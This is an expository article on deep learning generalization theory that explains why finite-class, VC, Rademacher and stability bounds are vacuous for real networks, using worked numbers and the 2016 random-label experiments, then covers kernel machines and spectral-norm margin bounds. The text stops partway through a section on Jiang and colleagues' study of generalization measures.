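# Vacuous generalization bounds and infinite-width limits in deep learning theory

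## What a generalization bound says and when it is vacuous

Deep learning theory is the part of computer science and statistics that tries to prove things about neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, and training uses examples to set them. Theorists ask which functions a network can represent, whether training finds a good one, and how well the trained network will do on data outside the training set. In practice, large networks usually do well on new data, but nobody can fully explain why.

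Many theorems about generalization are correct but uninformative about the networks people train. Some give an upper bound on the error rate that is above 100%. Others hold for networks with infinitely many units in each layer, which do not learn the way real ones do. The problem with the upper bounds is easier to see, and explaining it requires only a little probability.

### The setting

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image classification, consists of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers normally train on 50,000 of them and keep 10,000 for testing. Each example is a pair consisting of an image x and its correct label y. Theorists assume that all examples, in training and afterwards, are drawn independently from a single unknown probability distribution, which makes them independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Sterkenburg,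 Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, rightly call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. If a classifier is used on photographs from some other distribution, none of the guarantees below applies to it.

The 0-1 loss of a classifier on an example is 1 if it gives the wrong label and 0 if it gives the right one. Its population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, which is the probability of a mistake. We can't compute the population risk because we don't know the distribution of examples, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the n training examples. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk. The population risk therefore equals the empirical risk plus the gap, a tautology that Hardt and Recht (2021) point to in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* and that is central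 to the subject. When training brings the empirical risk to zero, the population risk equals the gap.

The usual training method is gradient descent. It starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that most reduces the average loss on the training examples, using a smooth stand-in for the 0-1 loss. The hypothesis class H is the set of all functions the method could return. For a neural network, theorists usually take H to be every function that some setting of the weights produces.

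A generalization bound is a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the gap is at most ε. The confidence parameter δ is a small number such as 0.05, and ε depends on δ, n, and some measure of how rich the class is.

### The finite-class bound

Start with a single classifier f that somebody picked before looking at any data. Its losses on the n examples behave like n independent flips of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such flips can stray from its expected value:

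P( |population risk − empirical risk| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving gives ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), which shrinks quickly as data accumulate.

The trained network cannot take the place of f because it depends on the sample, so its losses on that sample are no longer independent, as Nagarajan (2021) explains in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, gives an extreme example of a classifier that stores the training examples, returns the stored label for each of them, and gives a meaningless output for everything else. Its empirical risk is 0, but if no image ever appears twice, its population risk is 100%. Nagarajan explains that each function has its own set of unlucky samples, on which its empirical risk is misleading. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that each such set is improbable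 but doesn't identify the samples in it, and the sample that produced the memorizing classifier is always in that classifier's unlucky set.

The remedy is to control every function's unlucky samples together. Suppose H contains a finite number |H| of functions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that any function in H has a gap of ε or more is at most |H| · 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving again gives, for all functions in H at once,

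gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Because the inequality covers every function in the class, it covers whichever one training selects, even though that choice depends on the sample. Theorists use the term uniform convergence when empirical and population risk are close for every function in a class simultaneously. Telgarsky describes the approach as brute force, since it may control far more than anyone needs. Covering the whole class introduces the term ln|H| into the bound, but this term is small for small classes and is only 13.8 for a class of a million functions.

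### A bound of 19

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the image classifier Inception on CIFAR-10. The network has 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images, so it is overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than training examples. Without the usual measures against overfitting, it correctly labelled all of the training images and 85.75% of the test images.

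If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the whole network takes up 52,780,864 bits, so H contains at most 2 to the power 52,780,864 functions and ln|H| is at most about 36.6 million. The confidence term is negligible by comparison, at 3.7 for 95% confidence. Dividing their sum by 2n = 100,000 and taking the square root gives 19.1. The theorem therefore guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the network's error rate on new images exceeds its error rate on the training images by no more than 1,910 percentage points. This holds for any classifier, since the gap cannot exceed 100 percentage points.

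Small changes don't help much. Storing each parameter in a single bit would still leave a bound of 3.4. With 32-bit parameters, it would take about 18 million training images to bring the bound down to 1, and 1.8 billion to bring it down to 0.1. Hardt and Recht show that for a function with no mistakes on its sample, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is faster than 1/√n. This applies to a network with perfect training accuracy, but combining the faster rate with the same union bound gives 732, because the faster rate improves the bound only when n is large compared with ln|H|. A much shorter description of the network would help. To get the bound below 1 with 50,000 images, one would have to specify the network within its class using about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. Bounds that depend on description length are based on this idea.

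A result like 19.1 is called vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines a vacuous bound as one whose upper limit on the true error is trivial, such as an error above 100% in classification. A slightly stricter definition also includes bounds that are no better than random guessing. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a guaranteed error of at most 95% is also vacuous by this definition.

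Bounds for language models have to be compared with guessing, because the standard loss has no upper limit. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in bits per token. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) therefore compare bounds with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With V tokens in the vocabulary, a bound on the loss is vacuous if it is at least log₂ V bits per token, and a bound on the share of tokens where the model's top prediction is wrong is vacuous if it is at least 1 − 1/V. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, these thresholds are 15.6 bits and 99.998%.

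"Non-vacuous" is therefore a weak requirement. A guarantee that a language model's top prediction is wrong at most 99% of the time would meet it. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a stricter standard, calling a bound "tight" only if it is of the same order of magnitude as the best test errors reported on the dataset.

### Finer measures of a class

The value of 19 may only reflect a crude way of counting. The finite-class bound counts two settings of the weights separately even when they differ only in the last bit of one parameter and compute almost the same function. Statisticians have long had measures that avoid this problem and also work for infinite classes.

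The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The precise definition goes through shattering. A class of two-label classifiers shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways to mark the points with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces that marking. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points that do not lie in a row, and no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3 even though there are infinitely many lines. In the version that Hardt and Recht give, the gap for every function in the class is at most

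√( (VC · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n )

A class has uniform convergence for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Ordinary neural networks have finite VC dimension, but it can be enormous. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise. They proved that the largest possible VC dimension of a network with W weights in L layers grows like W · L · log W in the range of depths that people use, which is faster than the number of weights. Even under the generous assumption that a two-label network the size of the Inception example has a VC dimension of only W, the formula gives 18.9 with n still at 50,000. This is close to 19.1 only by coincidence.

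Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match pure noise on the inputs actually at hand. Attach to each training input xᵢ a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average that best agreement over all draws of the signs:

Rad(H) = E [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Telgarsky checks the definition of Rademacher complexity on three simple classes. A class with one function has complexity 0, the class of two constant functions, always +1 and always −1, has complexity about 1/√n, and a class that can produce every pattern of signs has complexity 1. For two-label classifiers under the 0-1 loss, the resulting bound on the gap is Rad(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ). This can improve on a bound based on VC dimension, which is a worst case over all possible inputs, because Rademacher complexity depends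 on the sample and can be much smaller if the inputs are easy. But Zhang and colleagues found that their networks could fit random labels, and so expected a Rademacher complexity close to 1, which would make this bound trivial too.

All three measures fail for the same reason. As Lotfi and colleagues note, a large network has some weight settings that fit the training data and label the test data correctly, and others that fit the training data just as well but get the test data wrong. A bound that holds for every function in the class must be at least as large as the generalization gap of the worst one. Gradient descent may never go near that function, but a bound on the whole class does not depend on what gradient descent does.

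### Testing on held-out data

An easy way to get a good bound is to hold 10,000 images out of training and test the network on them only once it is final. The network is then a single function chosen independently of these images, so the original form of Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound, regardless of the number of parameters. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is √( ln(2/0.05) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.0136. The Inception network, which has 1.6 million parameters, misclassified 14.25% of the test images, so its population risk lies between about 12.9% and 15.6%.

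The guarantee weakens if people use the test images to choose between networks. Under the finite-class bound, the margin widens from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points for the best of 1,000 networks, provided all of them were finished before anyone looked at the test set. Testing also uses data the network could have learned from. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners typically reserve between 10 and 35 percent of their data for testing.

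### Certifying a model and explaining a method

One theorem gives a bound of 1,910 percentage points, and another, with a simpler proof, gives 1.4. The held-out test is enough for deciding whether a particular network is good enough to use. Theorists kept working on the first kind of bound because bounds can have other uses. Nagarajan distinguishes explaining why a method generalizes from predicting how well a given model will perform, and adds a third use, finding ideas for better training algorithms.

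For prediction, or certification, the held-out bound is hard to beat. As an explanation it is empty. It amounts to the claim that the network does well on unseen images because it did well on some unseen images, and it leaves open how training on 50,000 examples produced a function that works on others. Nagarajan suggests a rule for telling the two apart: an explanation should use no more information than the learning algorithm had, so it has to work from the training data alone. (Later in the same thesis he comes to question the rule.)

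A small finite-class or VC bound would pass, and it would do both jobs. If a class is too poor to fit noise, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this was the great merit of the classical theory, which had a theorem connecting the simplicity of a class to a small generalization gap. Newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual network that training finds, such as its small weights, but Sterkenburg and colleagues see no similar theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to a small gap. Description-length bounds seem to me a partial exception, because they relate a property of the individual network to its gap, provided the coding scheme is fixed before seeing the data.

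A small bound computed without a separate test set may certify a network's performance but explain little about why it generalizes. PAC-Bayes bounds grow with the distance between what training produced and a reference distribution over networks, and several of the tightest ones use part of the training data to choose that reference. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that the resulting bounds are usually close to those obtained by training on that part and testing on the rest, and call the procedure an "unduly complex way to get test bounds". *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) also distinguishes these bounds from those whose reference does not depend on the data, since only the latter account for the whole learning process.

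Conversely, a vacuous bound can still be informative. Nagarajan suggests checking whether the bound changes with the true gap. It should shrink as the training set grows, grow as the labels get noisier, and not grow with the parameter count if the true gap doesn't. The finite-class bound does shrink as the training set grows. But it rises with every added parameter, whereas Hardt and Recht report that larger models often generalize better. The formula also depends only on |H|, n and δ, so the Inception network would get the same 19.1 if every label in its training set were random.

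## The random-label experiments of 2016

Zhang and colleagues copied the CIFAR-10 training set and replaced each image's label with one picked at random from the ten classes, so a photograph of a dog might be labeled an airplane. Then they trained the same networks on both sets with the same settings. Statisticians call this procedure a randomization test. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can't learn anything from them that helps with new images. A good explanation of why networks generalize therefore can't also apply to the copy, which rules out any complexity measure that has the same value in both runs.

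Training on the randomly labeled copy succeeded without slowing down much, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or slow down a lot. They summarized the result as "Deep neural networks easily fit random labels." Reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper scores of 10, 9 and 10, and it won a best paper award there in 2017.

### Random labels and random pixels

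The CIFAR-10 experiments used five networks: the small Inception network, the same network without batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside a network during training), a small version of AlexNet (an older image classifier), and two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In the MLPs, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, and each hidden layer has 512 units. For the runs below, Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual measures against overfitting, and they did not adjust the learning rate or its schedule for the random labels. All five networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

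| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

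Randomizing only the labels raised Inception's generalization gap from about 14 percentage points to about 90. Differences in parameter count don't explain the gaps on true labels either. The larger MLP has only 5% more parameters than Inception, but its gap is 48 points.

In the last column, the test images kept their true labels, so the training and test data came from different distributions. *Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) cautions that a theoretical bound need not hold exactly in that case. Giving the test images random labels too makes the data i.i.d. again, and every classifier then has a population risk of exactly 90%.

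Fitting random labels took longer than fitting the true labels, because the loss was slower to start falling, though it then fell quickly. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the slowdown at 1.5 to 3.5 times. A reader asked what results would have supported the VC theory. The reply was that training on random labels might have taken something like 100 times as many steps, or that networks might have been unable to fit random labels at all on datasets of this size.

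Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but the test error rose smoothly towards 90% as the fraction grew. So the networks learned the pattern that remained in the data and memorized the random labels.

In other runs, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the images by applying one fixed shuffle of the pixels to all of them, applying a different shuffle to each, or replacing the pixels with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The networks fitted these data too, even though Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, designed to detect local patterns that noise doesn't have. Noise and separately shuffled images were quicker to fit than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random images differ more from one another than natural images of the same category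 do.

ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The full-size Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, memorizing about 1.2 million of them. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Trained on the true labels without regularizers, the same network reached 59.80% test accuracy.

Hardt and Recht conclude that proving gradient descent reaches zero training loss may provide no information about generalization, because it also does so on random labels.

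### Fitting any labels with 2n + d weights

The experiments tried only a few random labelings. Zhang and colleagues also proved that for any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, and any n labels, some two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights fits all the labels exactly. The network computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(⟨a, x⟩ − bⱼ, 0)

Here ⟨a, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and all n hidden units share its d weights. Each unit has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ, which adds 2n more parameters.

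The proof first picks a so that ⟨a, x⟩ is different for every input, which lines the inputs up along a single axis. It places one threshold just before each input on that axis. The first input activates only the first unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on. Each new unit can correct the output at its own input without changing the outputs at earlier inputs, so one can set the output weights one at a time.

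Take three points in the plane, (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 4), with labels 1, 0 and 1. Choosing a = (1, 1) sends them to 1, 3 and 5 on the axis, and the thresholds can be 0, 2 and 4. Fitting the labels then means solving

- 1·w₁ = 1
- 3·w₁ + 1·w₂ = 0
- 5·w₁ + 3·w₂ + 1·w₃ = 1

The first equation gives w₁ = 1, the second then gives w₂ = −3, and the third gives w₃ = 5. The network has eight weights, which is 2·3 + 2. If the third label were 0, only w₃ would change, to 4. Each wⱼ has a nonzero coefficient in its own equation, so the equations have a solution for any labels. The function is of little use between the training points. Its output is 2 halfway between the first two points on the axis and −2 halfway between the last two.

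Zhang and colleagues used 50,000 CIFAR-10 images (n), cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours (d = 2,352), so 2n + d is 102,352. Inception has about 16 times as many weights. The theorem concerns one particular architecture and only guarantees that suitable weights exist. The experiments show that gradient descent finds such weights in networks people use.

### Why the classical bounds become trivial

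Like the finite-class bound, a VC bound does not depend on the labels and holds for every distribution, including CIFAR-10 images with uniformly random labels. On that distribution, the trained Inception network has a gap of about 0.9, so a valid bound must be at least 0.9. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap is 0.14 but the bound guarantees no better accuracy than guessing.

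The formulas give even larger numbers. Suppose a two-label network of this kind fits random labels on 50,000 images just as well. Rademacher complexity, the average best agreement between the class and random signs, is then close to 1. One successful run is strong evidence of this because flipping one sign changes the best agreement by at most 2/n, which puts the result of one draw within 0.02 of the average with probability above 99.99%. The Rademacher bound on the gap is then about 1.02 at 95% confidence.

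A class that could produce every labeling of the 50,000 images would have a VC dimension of at least 50,000, and the VC bound would be at least √(ln 50,000), or about 3.3. Nobody can test every labeling, but if training succeeds on more than half of them, a counting result called Sauer's lemma implies a VC dimension of at least 25,000 and a bound of at least 2.3.

The random-label experiments show that the part of the class gradient descent can reach is not small enough for classical theory to explain the good results on true labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 retrospective by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues on their own paper, calls the size of this part the effective capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if it were small, the gap between training error and population risk would also be small on random labels, and because population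 risk is high there, training error would have to be high too. Instead, gradient descent found networks that memorized the random labels with training error close to zero, so the effective class includes those networks.

Another classical approach, uniform stability, applies to the training method instead of the class. A method is uniformly stable with constant β if, for every training set, swapping one example for another changes the loss of the trained network on any example by at most β. The expected gap is then at most β. When an image with a random label is in the training set, the network predicts that label correctly. If the image is swapped out, the remaining data contain no information about its label, and the network gets it wrong 90% of the time, so β is at least 0.9. Because β is a worst case over all training sets, it has the same value when the labels are true.

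This affected earlier work by Hardt and Recht, two of the paper's authors. With Yoram Singer, they had used uniform stability to bound the generalization gap of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples. For neural networks, their bound allowed only very few passes over the data. A weaker kind of stability that depends on the data might still work. In their textbook, Hardt and Recht report training AlexNet twice on versions of ImageNet that differed in a single image. The distance between the two sets of weights grew less than linearly during training, which is slower growth than their theory can prove.

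### Explicit and implicit regularization

In classical theory, the standard remedy for a function class that is too rich is to regularize. Explicit regularization deliberately changes training to discourage overfitting. Zhang and colleagues tested data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and, on ImageNet, dropout (switching off random units during training).

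On CIFAR-10, Inception scored 89.05% on the test set with random cropping and weight decay and 85.75% with neither. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell from 77.84% with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay to 59.80% with none of them. Augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%. Regularization clearly helps, but 59.80% is still far above chance on a problem with 1,000 classes. The regularizers also didn't prevent memorization. Inception V3 with dropout and weight decay still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. On CIFAR-10, Inception fitted all the random labels with weight decay and 99.93% with random cropping, although the latter required longer training and a change to one setting.

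The exception was AlexNet on CIFAR-10. When trained with weight decay, it converged on true labels but not on random ones, as classical theory would have predicted. Weight decay can't be the main reason AlexNet generalizes, though, because turning it off lowered the test accuracy on true labels only from 77.36% to 76.07%.

That left the training algorithm as a possible explanation. An algorithm can favor certain solutions without being designed to, which is called implicit regularization. Linear models show how this can arise. Suppose a model predicts with ⟨w, x⟩ and has more weights than examples, so infinitely many w fit the data. Gradient descent starts at w = 0, and every step adds a multiple of some training input to w, so the final w is a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the solution with the smallest norm. Gradient descent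 therefore finds this solution without an explicit penalty on the norm.

Finding this solution requires only the inner products between pairs of inputs. Replacing them with another similarity function K gives a kernel machine, which predicts with a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. Without regularization, a kernel machine misclassified just 1.2% of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A small norm doesn't fully explain this accuracy, because when Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images with a wavelet filter, the error halved to 0.6% while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

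### Kernel machines do the same

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, argued that the puzzle did not come from depth or anything else specific to neural networks. They trained kernel machines to fit six real and two synthetic datasets exactly or almost exactly, and performance on test data was close to the best the machines reached at any point in training. On MNIST, kernel machines still did well above chance with 80% of the labels corrupted.

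They also compared two kernels. The Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak, needed 4 passes over the data to fit the true labels of MNIST and 7 to fit random ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it needed 8 passes for true labels and 21 for random ones. With the smooth Gaussian kernel, switching from true to random labels raised the number of passes from 20 to 873 on MNIST and from 46 to 1,066 on SVHN. The two kernels had very similar test accuracy. In this comparison, a large slowdown on random labels had little to do with how well a method generalized, though defenders of capacity measures would have hoped to see such a slowdown in neural networks.

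Noisy labels also make it harder to find a useful bound on the gap between training and test error. If the best possible classifier is wrong on a fraction q of new examples, a classifier with zero training error has a gap of at least q, however many examples it trains on. A useful bound must therefore fall between q and the error rate of guessing, which is a narrow range when the labels are very noisy. Belkin and colleagues knew of no bound precise enough to do this, and proved that bounds growing polynomially with the norm diverge for Gaussian kernels on noisy data.

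Belkin and colleagues also distinguished two ideas that are often both called "regularization." They used "regularization" to mean giving up some accuracy on the training data, and "inductive bias" to mean a preference among functions that fit the data equally well. A method that fits its data perfectly can only have an inductive bias. They therefore wanted to explain why the smallest-norm solution is a good choice, but they did not have an explanation.

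### How training on real data differs

A network that can memorize random labels doesn't necessarily memorize when the labels are real. In one experiment from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained an MLP for a single pass over the data from 100 different random starting points. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run. When they replaced the images with noise, the variation between examples was about what chance alone would produce. This suggests that real data contain patterns that many examples share and that networks pick up early.

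They also trained on data with partly random labels. Accuracy on held-out real examples peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set and then fell as it memorized the random labels. Enlarging the training set lengthened training much more for noise than for real data, as one would expect if new real examples, unlike random ones, are partly redundant.

Arpit and colleagues' results on regularization qualify the 2016 paper. With well-chosen settings, dropout sharply reduced how well a network fitted random labels and hardly affected its accuracy on real ones. Zhang and colleagues had used default settings, so the failure of their regularizers to prevent memorization is weaker evidence than it looked. Still, dropout can't explain why networks without any regularizer generalize. Arpit and colleagues agreed that the classical measures fail and concluded that capacity has to be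 defined relative to the data. They offered no data-dependent bound, and wrote that it was unclear why networks able to fit noise find solutions that generalize.

### Bounds that the test leaves open

Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, wrote that we could learn "nothing at all" about test performance from training performance. This is true if we look only at training accuracy, which was 100% in both Inception runs. But the two runs produced different networks, and a bound may depend on the labels or on the trained network. The argument against VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability applies only to quantities that stay the same when the labels change.

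Description length is one quantity that can differ between a network trained on random labels and one trained on true labels. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. Anyone who has the images and the memorizing network can recover all the labels, so no code chosen in advance can describe such networks in fewer bits on average. The finite-class formula gives a bound of 1.07 for 166,000 bits, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing general. True labels mostly follow from the images, so they impose no such minimum, and a network trained on them might have a much shorter description.

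A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* noted that a standard 2014 textbook already covered PAC-Bayes bounds and non-uniform learning, which splits a rich class into simpler subclasses and gives each its own bound. On this view, the experiments showed only that theorists had not yet found the right measure of complexity. That seems logically fair, though it does not identify the measure. *Bounding generalization error with input compression* later applied the randomization test to a data-dependent bound for infinitely wide networks, and the bound's values for true and random labels differed clearly on MNIST and two other image datasets.

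By 2021 researchers had produced many new bounds, including PAC-Bayes bounds, and a large literature on implicit regularization. Zhang and colleagues reviewed this work in their retrospective and still considered a full mathematical account out of reach. They compared deep networks with the perceptron, a linear classifier from 1958. By the 1960s theorists had proved that the perceptron generalizes if some linear rule labels all the data correctly, but nobody had a comparable theorem for deep networks. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside the retrospective, added that several newer complexity measures had seemed to correlate with good generalization, but that a more extensive study had found the correlation weak.

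## Bounds from weight norms and margins, and how they fared when measured

After 2016, theorists looked for bounds that depend on the trained weights instead of the number of weights. They had a precedent in the support vector machine, a linear classifier that picks the separating plane farthest from the nearest training examples. If that distance is large compared with the spread of the data, the classifier provably generalizes, even with more weights than examples. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to show that one success can have two explanations. VC theory is enough when examples far outnumber weights, but only the distance can explain why the classifier keeps working as the number of weights grows.

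### The spectral bounds

For a neural network, the counterpart of this distance is the margin, the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. But multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any prediction. Nagarajan points out that a bound using raw margins would therefore be invalid, so the margin has to be compared with the size of the weights.

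Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measure size by the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, written ‖W‖₂, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU units never push two vectors further apart, so the product of the spectral norms limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound by another route. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, put the two into a common form. Without constants and logarithms, it is

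population risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin ≤ γ) + (B / (γ√n)) · ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · R

Here B is the largest length an input can have and L is the number of layers. The first term is a stricter empirical risk that counts a training example as an error unless the network classifies it correctly by a margin of more than γ. A larger γ shrinks the second term but moves more examples into the first. Scaling up the last layer no longer helps, because it raises γ and the product by the same factor. The product is sensitive to depth. Ten layers contribute a factor of 1,024 if each has a spectral norm of 2, compared with a factor of 1 if each has a norm of 1.

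R measures how far training moved each layer from its initial weights Z, relative to the layer's spectral norm. With h units per layer, the two versions are

- Neyshabur and colleagues: R = L√h · √( Σ ‖W_k − Z_k‖_F² / ‖W_k‖₂² )
- Bartlett and colleagues: R = ( Σ ( ‖W_k − Z_k‖₂,₁ / ‖W_k‖₂ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The Frobenius norm, written with subscript F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The (2,1) norm sums the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. Bartlett and colleagues show that their bound is never worse than the other bound, up to logarithmic factors.

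The proof by Neyshabur and colleagues is simpler, though, and it explains why the product appears. Suppose someone adds noise to the weights, and the noise in each layer has a spectral norm of at most 1/L of the layer's own. Then the output changes by at most

e · B · (product of spectral norms) · Σ (noise norm / layer norm)

With five layers and 1% noise in each, this is 0.136 times B times the product. If the change is small compared with γ, the noise can't flip any prediction that has a margin above γ. Such a network does not need precise weights, and a PAC-Bayes theorem converts this tolerance into a generalization bound. Bartlett and colleagues instead count how many networks it takes to approximate the outputs of every network within given norm limits. That count replaces |H| in the finite-class bound, but it treats two networks as one if they compute almost the same function.

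Neither argument guarantees an improvement on parameter counting. Even in the best case, where B times the product is about as large as γ, Neyshabur and colleagues' bound is smaller than the VC bound only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. Since the Frobenius norm is at most √h times the spectral norm, this condition requires layers that stretch a few directions strongly and most others weakly.

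Bartlett and colleagues tested their measure by training AlexNet with plain stochastic gradient descent on true and random labels. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels and rose with the generalization gap. It kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth. They also divided each example's margin by the quantities in the bound and compared the distributions of these normalized margins. MNIST had much larger normalized margins than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 had larger ones than its randomly labeled copy. Without the normalization, the margin distributions for the true and random versions of CIFAR-10 looked alike.

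So the spectral measure passes the randomization test that VC dimension fails. But these experiments compared datasets and kept the architecture and training settings fixed. They also compared only relative sizes, and the bound itself is still far above 1 for realistic networks. Bartlett and colleagues also noted that nobody had proved that stochastic gradient descent finds networks with large normalized margins.

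### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the bounds at least shrink as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks with depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using a batch size of 1. They stopped each run once the network had classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10, which kept γ at 10 for every training set size n.

| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of doubling n |
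|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | falls by 26% |
| VC bound from depth and width | n^−0.5 | falls by 29% |
| Distance of weights from initialization | at least n^0.4 | rises by at least 32% |
| Product of spectral norms | n | doubles |
| Both spectral bounds | at least n^0.68 | rise by at least 60% |

With 16 times as much data, the test error falls to about 30% of its former value, while the bounds grow to more than six times theirs. In the formula, the product contributes a factor of n, and dividing by √n leaves n^0.5, so the rest of the growth must come from R. Theorists had replaced the parameter count with norms, which themselves depend on n. The old VC bound is far too large to be useful for such networks, but it does fall at roughly the right rate.

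Nagarajan and Kolter tested several changes that might stop the bounds from growing with n. Setting γ to the median margin slowed the growth to n^0.48, but it counts half of the training set as errors. Networks of width 128 and 2,000 gave even steeper growth. With a squared-error loss, which does not drive the weights to grow indefinitely, the distance from initialization and the spectral norms still increased with n. For a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds fell, but only as n^−0.066, while the test error fell as n^−0.35.

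Batch size had the largest effect. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds shrank as n^−0.23 and the test error as n^−0.44, so doubling the data lowers the bounds by 15% and the error by 26%. The claim that the bounds grow with more data therefore holds for small batches but not for training in general. At a fixed 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold.

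Another measurement suggests why distance in weight space is a poor guide to generalization. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initialization on two different samples. The two sets of weights were further apart when the samples were larger, yet every network on the straight line between them had the same test error. The noise of training evidently moves the weights a long way without raising test error, but the bounds grow with the whole distance. Nagarajan and Kolter later attributed the problem to uniform convergence itself, and proved that it fails in some simple settings.

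### Which measures track generalization

A bound can be far too large and still correctly rank networks by how well they generalize. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 measures, some from theorems and others from experiments, rank networks. They chose seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width), gave each three values, and trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with all 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total above 10,000 networks. They trained all the networks to about the same loss, so that the loss could not be used to predict which ones generalized better.

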